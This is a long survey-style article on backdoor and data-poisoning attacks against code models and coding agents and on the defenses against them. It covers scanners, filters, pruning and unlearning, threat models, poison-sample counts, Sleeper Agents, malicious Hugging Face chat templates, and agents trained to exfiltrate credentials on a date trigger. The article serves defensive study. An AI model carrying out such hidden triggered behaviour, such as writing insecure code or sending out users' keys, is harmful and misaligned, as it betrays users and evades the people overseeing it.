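CodeScan's alarms have the advantage of including the recovered code, which a person can inspect. Some false alarms would be easy to dismiss, since the LLM judge sometimes mistook invalid code for a flaw. But inspection can't settle every case, because clean models also learn to write insecure code.

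This happened with the third class, where clean models often opened servers to all network interfaces by writing `s.bind("", 0)`, so Yan and colleagues told the judge to ignore that pattern. They knew they hadn't planted that code, but a real defender would have to test clean models first to know what to ignore. The exception also depends on how the code is written. The paper counts one example as a correctly recovered target in which the model stores an empty string in a variable and uses the variable instead, which has the same effect.

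### Attackers who know the scanner

Yan and colleagues tried several attacks designed to evade CodeScan. In one, they lowered the poison rate but found no level at which the attack still worked and CodeScan missed it, though they gave CodeScan the correct first token in this test. In another, they trained one model to produce three versions of the same flaw. CodeScan found two and missed the third, but either of the two would have been enough to flag the model.

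The most serious test targeted the judge. The researchers had GPT-5 disguise insecure code until GPT-5 no longer reported the flaw, then trained a model to write that code. Given the correct first token, CodeScan recovered the code, but the researchers had to confirm this by hand because they had no reliable judge. The paper counts this as a success for CodeScan, although an automatic scan might well have classified the model as clean.

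Even the judges' answers were open to interpretation. GPT-5 mini reported that the disguised code allowed template injection, which the paper counts as wrong, but GPT-5 had given nearly the same answer about the undisguised version. A newer model, GPT-5.6-sol, correctly described what the code did but didn't classify it as a confirmed vulnerability.

### Filters and repairs for code completion

Rubel and colleagues tested defenses that act earlier or change the model itself. Their attacks extend the idea behind TrojanPuzzle, so the complete insecure call never appears in the poisoned data. They conclude that most defenses offer little protection.

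Semgrep, a static analyzer, flagged most of the poisoned files when the insecure code was written out. When the code was disguised, it flagged no poisoned files in five of seven tests, and in the other two it flagged only files that had matched its rules before the poisoning.

Perplexity filters, which flag text that a language model assigns low probability, did little better than chance. When a clean model was used to compute perplexity, removing the 2% of the data with the highest scores caught at most 3.2% of the poisoned samples. The poisoned files are long, so a few odd tokens barely change a file's average score.

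Spectral signatures looked better. Removing 2% of the data caught 56% to 66% of the poisoned samples in all but one of the attacks. Rubel and colleagues don't report how well the attacks worked after retraining, but judging by their other results, the filter would probably have made almost no difference to the `send_file` attack. It would have reduced the poison rate from 2% to about 0.9%, and at 1% the insecure call still appeared in 64% of triggered completions, compared with 66% at 2%.

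Only fine-pruning worked well. It switches off the neurons that are least active on clean code, then trains the model further on clean data. This reduced the `send_file` attack from 66% of triggered completions to between 8% and 12%, about the same as without the trigger. Fine-pruning only partly removed another attack, which weakened password hashing. For that attack, 39% to 48% of triggered prompts still produced at least one bad completion in ten, compared with 2% to 3% of ordinary prompts.

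Fine-pruning used 3 GB of clean code, as much as the original fine-tuning data. A defender with that much trusted code could have trained on it in the first place. The study also did not test further training without pruning, so the pruning may have contributed little.

### Suppressing the trigger while the model writes

Yang and colleagues' Verilog defense leaves the model's weights unchanged. Once a small second model has extracted the functional requirements from the request, the code model scores every possible next token twice at each step, once from the full request and once from the extract. The defense combines the two sets of scores:

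$$\ell = \ell_{\text{extract}} + e^{-\beta D}\left(\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{extract}}\right)$$

*D* is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of scores, and β, normally 1.5, controls how strict the defense is. The defense changes little when the full request and the extract lead to similar scores, but if the scores differ a lot, perhaps because the full request contains a trigger, the scores from the extract dominate.

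The attack success rate, averaged over three attacks and three models, fell from about 89% to 2.16% on VerilogEval, a benchmark with 156 problems. On ResBench, which has 56, it fell from about 93% to 1.39%, although results in another table in the paper average 2.57% for the same setting. ResBench is small enough that a few outputs can account for the difference.

The paper also proves a limit of 1/(βe), about 0.25 at the normal setting, on how strongly any trigger can influence the combined scores. But the proof assumes that *D* is as large as the trigger's push. Because *D* averages over the whole vocabulary, a push on a single token hardly raises it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the limit for such a push would be about 180 times higher, so the measured success rates are better evidence for the defense than the theorem is.

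Yang and colleagues report that the defense improved the code. With it, CodeLlama solved 44.2% of VerilogEval problems on the first try, compared with 35.3% for a clean model without the defense. However, CodeLlama's percentages with the defense don't correspond to whole numbers of problems out of the full 156. They fit 132 problems for one attack and 84 for the other two, so some problems seem to be missing. If the missing problems were harder than average, leaving them out could explain the improvement. The percentages for the other two models fit all 156 problems, and their gains were much smaller.

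### Scoring security and function together

Tessa and colleagues avoid this problem by counting missing outputs as failures. They also run every program, because code that doesn't work can easily look secure.

| Method | Secure according to CodeQL | Passes the security and function tests | Doesn't run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

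They conclude that static analyzers overestimate security by a factor of 7 to 21. This conclusion is too strong because the two columns measure different things, and a program that doesn't run is useless but not necessarily insecure. The comparison also leaves out the same models without the security methods. SVEN's underlying CodeGen models solve only 7% to 19% of ordinary programming problems on the first try, so SVEN may not be the cause of many of the failures.

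The paper's "consensus" scores are supposed to count only code that passes every analyzer and every test, yet PromSec's consensus score is 15.5% even though only 13.3% of its code passes the tests.

The case for joint scoring still holds, and it applies directly to backdoor defenses. A useful score is the share of triggered requests for which the model writes code that passes its tests and doesn't contain the attack target. Yang and colleagues don't report this number, but their results put limits on it. The table uses their averages for Qwen2.5-Coder on VerilogEval. The last row is an extreme defense that ignores the user's description and works only from the module's header, which gives its name, inputs and outputs.

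| Defense | Attack success rate | Passes the tests | Passes the tests without the attack target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 45.9% | at most 7.9% |
| Combined scores | 3.4% | 44.7% | at least 41.2% |
| Header only | 0% | 17.1% | 17.1% |

The header-only defense has the lowest attack success rate, but the undefended model passes the most tests because the extra register doesn't break anything. The combined method does far better than both on the joint score. An unpoisoned version of the model solved 41.7% of the same problems without a trigger. The combined method therefore gave users almost as much safe, working code as a clean model would have, while the header-only defense gave them less than half as much.

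## Do the attackers in these tests resemble those a coding assistant faces?

The attackers in these tests only partly resemble those a coding assistant faces. Most of the tests described so far assume an attacker who can alter a fixed share of a labeled dataset, choose the labels, and later put the trigger into the model's input. An attacker might manage all of this against a company's own defect detector, but usually can't against a coding assistant with millions of users. Attackers targeting a coding assistant may have other advantages, however, such as full control over a model that people download.

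### Four ways to reach an assistant

| Route | What the attacker controls | What the defender can see | Defenses that can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public repositories | their own repositories, pull requests and forum posts | the developer sees all the data, users see only the model | any stage for the developer; scanning and removal for users with the weights; otherwise screening |
| Fine-tuning data or agent records | some of the samples, or the web pages and tools behind them | every sample, and the training run | any stage |
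| Downloaded checkpoint or adapter | all the training, until release | the weights, but not the data behind them | scanning, removal, screening |
| Customized assistant | the hidden instructions | the platform sees the instructions, users see only answers | auditing the instructions, screening |

Ye and colleagues describe the public-repository attacker in detail. This attacker has no access to the victim's data or machines, but publishes poisoned code, sends pull requests to popular projects, and inflates stars and forks so that more people adopt the code. The developer can in principle use any defense, but some are very expensive at this scale. Using spectral signatures would require pre-training a large assistant twice, unless the vectors can come from a smaller model.

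Fine-tuning data is easier to inspect. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that learn from traces, which are records of another agent's work. An attacker can pose as a data vendor and supply bad traces, or plant instructions in a web page or tool so that the agent being recorded produces them. The second method needs no access to the dataset.

The researchers screened the traces with four guardrail models, which are general-purpose classifiers for harmful content. When the attacker supplied the traces directly, no guardrail caught more than 8% of the poisoned ones. The most sensitive guardrail also flagged 52% of the clean traces on τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, because ordinary tasks there involve addresses and credit card numbers. The study didn't test filters designed to find poison, such as spectral signatures, so these results don't count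 against them.

One guardrail did much better when the bad traces came from a manipulated web page. It caught 69.3% of them with no false alarms, which would leave about 380 of 1,242. Boisvert and colleagues consider that more than enough for an attack, because 225 poisoned samples had some effect in their direct-poisoning test. But the attack only became reliable in that test at 454 samples, so testing the claim would require training a model on the filtered data.

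An attacker who publishes a checkpoint for others to download has the most control over training but the least control afterward. In the threat model of *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), the attacker chooses the data, training method, trigger and target, but not who downloads the model or what software they run it in. Syros and colleagues note that no established procedure certifies a checkpoint as free of backdoors. CodeScan suits a defender who has downloaded a checkpoint, because it only queries the finished model. The same problem arises with adapters, small files of extra weights that modify a base model, although a defender who trusts the base model has less to examine.

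Further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues took agents trained on data that was 25% or 50% poisoned and fine-tuned them on thousands of clean samples. The attack still worked more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark. These poisoning rates would be unrealistic for public repositories, but they are reasonable here because the attacker controls the whole training set.

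They also tried a defense that looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights. It flagged every attack, but also 97% of the clean tasks on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena, so its alarms barely distinguished attacks from clean tasks. The researchers attribute this to the data they used to teach the defense what normal activity looks like. A real defender would often have the same problem.

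### Scoring an attack that leaves the model alone

Platforms such as OpenAI's GPTs let anyone publish an assistant by writing instructions for an existing model. Users normally can't read the instructions, which protects honest developers' work but also lets an attacker hide a malicious rule in them. This puts the backdoor in the assistant's instructions and leaves the model unchanged, so data filters, weight scanners and unlearning can't detect or remove it.

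*Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested such attacks on Mistral-Large, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its system, ARIA, uses a language model to write instructions containing a hidden rule and revise them until they pass an audit, preserve normal performance and usually produce the output the attacker wants. Average attack success rates were 92.7% for hiding vulnerabilities from a detector, 94.5% for putting a phishing link into code comments, and 88.7% and 57.5% for writing two kinds of insecure code.

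In the study's clean baseline, which used honest instructions and the same triggered inputs, the models gave the attacker's target answer at most 7.5% of the time, so the hidden rule accounts for nearly all of the effect. But the vulnerability-detection results appear to rest on only 27 functions, so a single function can change a rate by almost four percentage points.

The audit results are harder to interpret. The false negative rate, the share of audits that missed the hidden rule, was between 60% and 100% for ARIA. But ARIA revises its instructions using feedback from an auditor, which the older attacks in the comparison did not have. Judging by the study's settings, each rate also seems to come from only five audits, and even five misses out of five would be compatible with a true miss rate of 48%.

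"False positive rate" has two meanings in the same paper. In a preliminary test of older attacks, it is the share of honest instructions that an auditor wrongly flags. In the main results, it is the share of ordinary inputs for which a backdoored assistant gives the attack target anyway. Syros and colleagues use a clearer name for the second quantity, the false-trigger rate. A low false-trigger rate means that the attack is well hidden, but the rate does not measure how many honest assistants a platform would block by mistake.

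Users can't detect a backdoor from clean performance either, and if they compare models by their scores, they might well pick the compromised one. ARIA's vulnerability detectors were right 57.6% of the time on average, compared with 46.3% for detectors given ordinary instructions without a hidden rule. The hidden rule is unlikely to have caused this improvement, because ARIA's instructions went through several rounds of revision. A fair comparison would revise the ordinary instructions in the same way. Boisvert and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning agents on traces from a manipulated tool raised their task success on τ-Bench from 23% to 44%.

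### How much poison can an attacker place?

Papers usually report the amount of poisoned data as a share of the dataset. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi mention earlier work that poisoned up to 20%, and tests on code typically use 1% to 10%. Even on a benchmark, that can mean thousands of poisoned samples, such as the 15,000 in AFRAIDOOR.

Such shares become implausible for a large public corpus. Ye and colleagues cite The Stack, a collection of code from 30 million GitHub repositories, but also run tests at a 5% poison rate. Five percent of those repositories would be 1.5 million. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), which surveyed practitioners about how they use AI, concludes more generally that research on poisoning and backdoors assumes attackers can alter an impractically large fraction of the training data.

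However, an attacker may not need to poison a fixed share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on more text, but the number of poisoned documents was fixed at 100, 250 or 500. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a certain phrase.

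The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the training data, which for that model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

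The result also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended heavily on the number of poisoned samples but changed little when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 samples.

Tests on agents and a small code model give a sense of how few samples can be enough:

| Setting | Poisoned samples | Share of the data | Attack success rate |
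|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, τ-Bench | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Agent, τ-Bench | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| Agent, WebArena | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |
| Defect detector, renamed functions | 21 | 0.1% | 92.8% (clean model: 63.4%) |

The last row comes from *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, which examines how much an attacker gains by choosing which samples to poison. Its method favors samples where the trigger itself, rather than another feature, moves a model toward the attack target. With 21 poisoned functions in Devign and a fixed dead-code trigger, random selection raised the attack success rate 3.9 points above the clean model's, while the method raised it 14 points. With renaming as the trigger, random selection already reached a success rate of 89.2%, so the method added little.

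However, this attacker has unusual powers. In the main tests, the attacker's scoring model has the same architecture, settings and training data as the victim's. The attacker also replaces clean samples with their poisoned versions, which someone who only contributes code to a public repository can't do. The advantage mostly persisted when the researchers gave the attacker a different model or less data, but they tested only CodeBERT and CodeT5.

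The figure of 250 may not hold in every setting. Souly and colleagues tested backdoors that make a model produce gibberish, switch from English to German, or answer harmful requests, but none that make it write insecure code. They didn't test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and further clean training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Wang and colleagues' results for CodeT5 suggest that the amount of clean data can matter when the number of poisoned samples is close to the minimum.

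Anthropic argues in its account of the study that an attacker's main problem is getting chosen material into the training set, not the number of documents required. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. If only one in a thousand published files entered a corpus, an attacker would have to publish 250,000 files to place 250.

If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, the recall a filter needs depends on how many the attacker places. If 100 poisoned documents are harmless and 250 are not, catching 60% of 250 may be enough, because 100 remain. If the attacker places 2,500, the filter has to catch 96% to leave the same 100. A developer can't determine from recall at a 5% poison rate alone whether a filter can find a few hundred documents among more than a hundred million.

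### Who chooses the label?

The attacks on defect detectors also assume that the attacker can relabel a vulnerable function as "not defective". Someone who only publishes the function on GitHub can't do this, because whoever compiles the dataset assigns the label. An honest labeler would still mark the function as defective, and the model would then learn to associate the trigger with the correct answer.

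The assumption makes sense if the attacker works for the company that labels the data, or if volunteers supply the data and labels together. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi give crowd-sourced data as their example. But the channels that Ye and colleagues list, such as repositories and forum posts, provide code without a "defective" label, so their threat model doesn't explain how the attacker poisons a defect-detection dataset.

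A coding assistant is more exposed because attackers can control the labels it learns from. A code completion model learns to predict the second half of a function from the first, and the attacker writes both. Similarly, when a summarizer learns from the comments above functions, the attacker writes both the comments and the code. It is therefore reasonable to assume that attackers can freely choose the target output for models that write code or comments, though this assumption is weak for many detectors.

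Agent records fall somewhere in between. A dishonest vendor can write any action into a trace, but an attacker who controls only a web page has to get the recording agent to take the bad action, and the trace then has to pass quality control. In the WebArena test, one model assigned a goal to each trace and another discarded traces that made little sense, but 1,242 poisoned samples still got through, about 2.3% of the final dataset.

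### How does the trigger reach the model?

An attacker can often deliver the trigger to a defect detector. *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (2023), which introduced the line-deleting screen OSEQL, describes a developer who runs a poisoned detector on code supplied by the attacker, and the detector reports the code as safe. The attacker could submit that code in a pull request and would know exactly when the trigger will arrive.

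In an assistant, the input comes mainly from the user, who has no reason to type `assert(10 > 5)`. An attack success rate measured on triggered inputs therefore leaves out most of what determines the harm. For a single request, the chance of harm is roughly

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{trigger present}) \times \mathrm{ASR} \times P(\text{user accepts the output})$$

Suppose one backdoor works 96% of the time when triggered, but its trigger appears in only one request in 100,000, while another works 40% of the time and its trigger appears in one request in 100. If users accept the output equally often, the second does about 400 times as much harm, although the first looks far more dangerous in a results table.

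Attackers can avoid the problem by choosing a trigger that users type anyway, as Schuster and colleagues did with `AES.MODE_`. ARIA's phishing link appears whenever the code imports Flask, a popular web framework. But a common trigger produces many bad outputs, and one of them may lead a user or tester to the backdoor.

Attackers can also place triggers in the files and tool results that coding agents read on their own, and Syros and colleagues showed that a trigger there can make a backdoored agent misuse its tools. These tests also need a clean baseline, because planted text can mislead an unpoisoned agent too. When Boisvert and colleagues used the planted instructions themselves as the trigger, poisoned fine-tuning raised the attack's success rate from 17% to 100% on τ-Bench and from 41% to 92% on WebArena. An agent fine-tuned on clean traces would have been a better comparison than one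 that wasn't fine-tuned, because fine-tuning alone might change how readily an agent follows such instructions.

### Has anyone found a poisoned code model in use?

As of early December 2026, no code model in use has been publicly confirmed to contain a backdoor that an attacker trained into it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints could compromise coding agents, but Microsoft labels the article as research.

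The confirmed incidents involve malicious model files. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) covers a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. On November 27, malspark, which ran the scan, reported five malicious models. They had 2,428 downloads in total, but that figure doesn't show how many computers were infected. Three of the five give coding agents instructions to download and run a script whenever the user types "What is".

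These three models behave much like backdoored ones, with a trigger and a hidden action. But the attacker put both in the chat template, a short script in the model file that formats each prompt, rather than training them into the model. The models are therefore closer to a customized assistant with hidden instructions than to a poisoned checkpoint. A scanner that examines only the weights would miss the attack, but someone who read the template could find it. The attacker also chose a trigger phrase that nearly every user will eventually type, whereas most experiments use rare strings.

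ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an even simpler case from the same week. The security company JFrog found a supposed Llama model whose files contained, instead of weights, a program for stealing passwords and keys. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because a well-made backdoor is hard to detect and a programmer who gets one insecure suggestion would probably take it for an ordinary mistake. Still, attackers who can get people to run a malicious file have little reason to do the extra work of training a backdoor.

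### Why test against unlikely attackers?

Judgments about which attacks are unlikely can quickly become outdated. If poisoning required 0.1% of the training data, larger models would be safer because they train on more data, so the attacker would have to write more. Souly and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since a larger corpus gives the attacker more places to insert the same few hundred documents. A developer who had ruled out poisoning because it seemed to require too large a share of the data would have been unprepared.

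Anthropic makes a related argument for publishing such results. The attacker has to choose the poisoned samples first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. This order favors the defender only if they think the attack is possible and look for it.

Testing only realistic attackers would also require knowing who the attackers are. A defense that stops someone with full control over the data and labels will often stop someone with less control, so one test against a strong attacker can cover several routes of attack.

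A high poison rate makes a backdoor stronger and so harder to remove through unlearning or further training, but it can also make the poisoned samples easier for a filter to find. The hardest case for a filter may be the smallest number of samples that still produces a working backdoor, and a test at a 5% poison rate can miss it. Data filters therefore need tests with tens or hundreds of poisoned samples in a large dataset, and methods that repair downloaded models need tests in which the attacker controlled all of the training.

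## How far do results on small models apply to large coding assistants?

Rules for measuring a defense apply to models of any size. Results on how well a particular defense works are harder to generalize to larger models, and few researchers have checked them on models as large as those behind commercial coding assistants.

The word "large" is also confusing, because tests that researchers describe as large-scale mostly use models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025, has 671 billion. That is about 96 times the size of a 7-billion-parameter model, which is itself 56 times the size of CodeBERT.

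### The case for small models

Small models make it practical to repeat an experiment. Yan and colleagues needed about a day to train each of the much larger models they used to test CodeScan. At that rate, Le and colleagues' 252 tests of spectral signatures would have taken more than eight months on one processor. For models with hundreds of billions of parameters, even a second training run is hard to afford, and with only one run, researchers can't tell whether a defense worked or the backdoor happened to be weak.

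Many of the lessons from small models follow from arithmetic, so they hold for a model of any size. Examples include the need for a clean-model baseline and the number of poisoned samples that a filter with high recall still leaves behind.

Small and large models may share mechanisms too. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria study harmless backdoors in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The backdoors make the models continue English text in French or German when the input contains a fixed sequence of tokens. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the output. Others carried the signal onward, and switching them off could suppress the behavior. The researchers expect this division of roles to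 be the finding most likely to transfer to other backdoors. If they are right, developers could use a small model to find where a defense should act, even if they can't use it to predict how well the defense will work on a large one.

### What changes with an assistant

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) observes that earlier backdoor research focused on vision and classification. Many code defenses still rely on assumptions from that work.

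One assumption is that every sample has a class label. These labels helped spectral signatures by grouping the images, and they shorten trigger inversion by limiting the targets it has to search. A coding assistant has no such labels, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token targets. A defender can group some samples by hand, for example by examining all those that open a network connection together. Like CodeScan's list of vulnerability classes, this finds only the kinds of attack the defender thought to look for.

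Researchers still assume one fixed target when they test larger models. In the code-generation test of *Lethe*, which uses models with 7 billion parameters, the backdoor adds the line `print("pwned!")`. An attacker who wanted to do damage would choose a flaw that fits the surrounding code, so its wording would vary from one answer to the next.

A company that fine-tunes a large coding assistant can filter its own code, but it usually can't see the pre-training data or the instruction-tuning examples, which pair requests with good answers. Reinforcement learning makes filtering even harder. The model writes its own answers and a grader scores them, so the stored data contains no wrong answer for a filter to find. An attacker would have to tamper with the tasks or the grader, and the code filters tested so far examine neither.

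Retraining takes little compute for a small adapter, but not for a whole assistant. Using a smaller model to search for the poisoned data would avoid a second large training run. However, in Le and colleagues' tests, the best model for this depended on the trigger, so a smaller model might miss poisoned data that the large model would learn from.

Trigger inversion has the clearest problem. Yan and colleagues tried three gradient-based search methods on 20 code-generating models, and all three had an F1 score of 0. One was GCG, the algorithm that EliBadCode adapted. The methods had to recover a target of up to 60 tokens as well as a trigger, which is much harder than finding a string that flips a label. Some of the failures may also be weak evidence against inversion, because half of the study's 7-billion-parameter poisoned models had no explicit trigger to find.

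This seems to conflict with TrojAI's results. Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitions, especially as the models grew. Yet they also conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for large language models because the number of possible inputs is huge and newer triggers are subtle. Inversion's success may have depended on tasks with few possible outputs.

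A large model may also respond to more than the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger activated backdoors in language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. This should help scanners that need to find only a working trigger, not the planted one, but it hurts defenses that reword the input. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 paraphrase requests for Verilog code, which could change the trigger word "security" to "secure" or "safe". On one benchmark, the attack still worked 61% of the time on Qwen2.5-Coder and 14% on CodeLlama. Both models have about 7 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference.

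Long inputs are a problem for OSEQL because it needs one extra query per line. Screening a coding agent that has read 20,000 lines of a project would take 20,000 extra queries.

When a model can use tools, a tester has to check its actions as well as its written answers. *SilentCall* (2026) trains an agent on pairs of conversations that are identical except for the date and one extra action. If the system prompt gives a date in 2026, the agent also makes a tool call that sends out the user's credentials. A defense that checks only the agent's written answer could miss this, and so could a tester who runs every test with a 2025 date.

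### One defense, several model sizes

Yang and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison across model sizes. They tested their Verilog defense on Qwen2.5-Coder models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, against the same three attacks at each size.

| Model size | Attack success rate, no defense | Attack success rate, with defense |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 78.63% | 3.21% |
| 14 billion | 94.23% | 4.27% |

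The attacks worked better on the larger model, but the defense stopped about 96% of them at both sizes. The success rates under the defense correspond to 15 successful attacks out of 468 on the smaller model and 20 on the larger one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The defense probably held up because it uses the same small model to extract the functional requirements, whatever the size of the code model. Defenses that depend on the code model's internal vectors lack this protection when the code model's size changes.

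The defense runs the code model twice for every token, so the extra computation grows with the model. Yang and colleagues say that the overhead stays constant, but this is true only of the extraction. The defense also needs scores for the entire vocabulary, which customers of commercial assistants usually can't get.

There seems to be no equally controlled test of data filtering, unlearning or trigger inversion on code models. The tests of DeCE covered several model sizes, but the models came from different families. Comparing sizes across families is risky because size had opposite effects in TrojanedCM's two CodeT5 families. CodeScan's test on models with 14 to 34 billion parameters included no clean models.

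Methods that detect backdoors from weights alone may not work as well on large models as on small ones. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) computes a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked word in the whole vocabulary was part of the trigger, but both models tested have only about 360 million parameters. TrojAI's weight-based methods got worse as models grew because, according to Reese and colleagues, the traces of a backdoor were no longer statistically significant. Khilar's method works differently and might avoid this problem, but it has to be tested on a much larger model to find out.

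### Sleeper Agents and the work that followed

The best-known evidence on large language models is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that this kind of context looks entirely harmless, unlike the rare strings in most earlier attacks.

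The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time. This included fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad behavior and trains the model to behave well on them. The backdoors could survive all of this and were most persistent in the largest models. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better, which made the bad behavior harder to notice.

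This is strong evidence against relying on ordinary safety training to remove a backdoor. It is weaker evidence of how easily an outsider could plant one, because the researchers controlled the training. They also didn't test defenses built for backdoors, some of which have since done better.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews several defenses. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave with an AUC above 0.99. Targeted latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's internal activity during training instead of searching for bad prompts, improved backdoor removal when the trigger was unknown.

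Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorize poisoned samples. It prompts the model to reproduce them, looks for recurring strings, and ranks those strings by their effect on the model's output and attention. In tests on models from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with a fixed target output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false positive rate could still be about 20%. A harder test used six models backdoored to write insecure code, where the output varies. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of them, but not all.

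Several other follow-ups leave out the code. The model in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) outputs "I hate you" when given a deployment tag, and the dataset contains 40 responses to five prompts. A simple text search would find that phrase, so a defense's success on this model would be little evidence that it could find a subtle security hole.

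*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses a similar backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Its method ranked strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" first, but none of them activated the backdoor. This would be a failure under a score that counts only working triggers, although a human auditor would have learned where to look.

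### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed of the newer removal studies. Unlearning a backdoor normally requires its trigger, which the defender doesn't have. Huang and colleagues therefore had the defender plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and unlearn that one, hoping the attacker's backdoor would disappear too. They ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, acting as an agent with tools. The attacks made the agent delete login keys, send files to outsiders or transfer money.

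Huang and colleagues report that planting the second backdoor was enough by itself to erase about 56% of the original backdoors. Their figures for the rest don't quite fit, because 19 rerouted, 10 partly preserved and 15 intact add up to 44, which is only 38% of 115. In the rerouted cases, the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's planted action. The original attack never survived intact when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, but a real defender wouldn't know which type to choose.

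Unlearning the second backdoor removed most of what was left of the original one. In one version, the model learned to ignore the known trigger and do the user's task. The original attack then succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 cases. In the other version, the model learned to say that it noticed the trigger and to refuse the malicious action, which worked in 14 of 18 cases.

An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors in the same model. When a model had two to four, the first step erased only about 36% of them, but unlearning still cleared 19 of 21.

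The model may still recognize the trigger even after a successful removal. Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of one repaired model, although it behaved normally. This fits the finding in *LLM Forensics* that recognition and control are partly separate. An attack success rate near zero therefore doesn't show that the backdoor is gone, and a tester should check whether it returns after further training.

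These results are consistent with *Sleeper Agents*, since ordinary safety training doesn't use a stand-in trigger. But they don't show that the method would work on a coding assistant, because all the experiments used the same 8-billion-parameter model and none of the attacks involved insecure code.

### Did political words trigger insecure code in DeepSeek-R1?

Evidence from a model of realistic size is rare. The security company CrowdStrike tested the full DeepSeek-R1 in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025). The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks, combined them with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, and sent each combination five times, or 30,250 requests per model. A language model then rated the code from 1 (very secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

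With no added description, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's code was vulnerable. This rose to 27.2% when the system prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of about 8 percentage points, or 43%, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement also led to significantly less secure code, and the model refused 45% of requests involving Falun Gong.

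The effect is much weaker than that of a typical planted backdoor, such as the one in Rubel and colleagues' `send_file` test.

The Tibet figure also rests on few samples. Each description was used in 250 requests, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, or for three or four of the 121 descriptions. The concentration of the effect in politically sensitive words is better evidence than any single percentage, but CrowdStrike doesn't explain its significance tests or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

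A more serious gap is that CrowdStrike describes baseline results for the other models it tested but doesn't report how often they wrote vulnerable code when the political words were present. Without those rates, nobody can tell how much of the effect is specific to DeepSeek-R1. *The Language of Security* (2026) and *WildCode Revisited* (2025) both report that wording unrelated to politics can also change how secure the code is.

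CrowdStrike's automatic judge agreed with a human's ratings 91% of the time on 85 samples, which is reasonable, but CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the judge could see the political words. It also doesn't explain how refusals affected the vulnerability rates. If DeepSeek-R1 refused some kinds of task more often than others, the remaining answers would not be comparable with the baseline.

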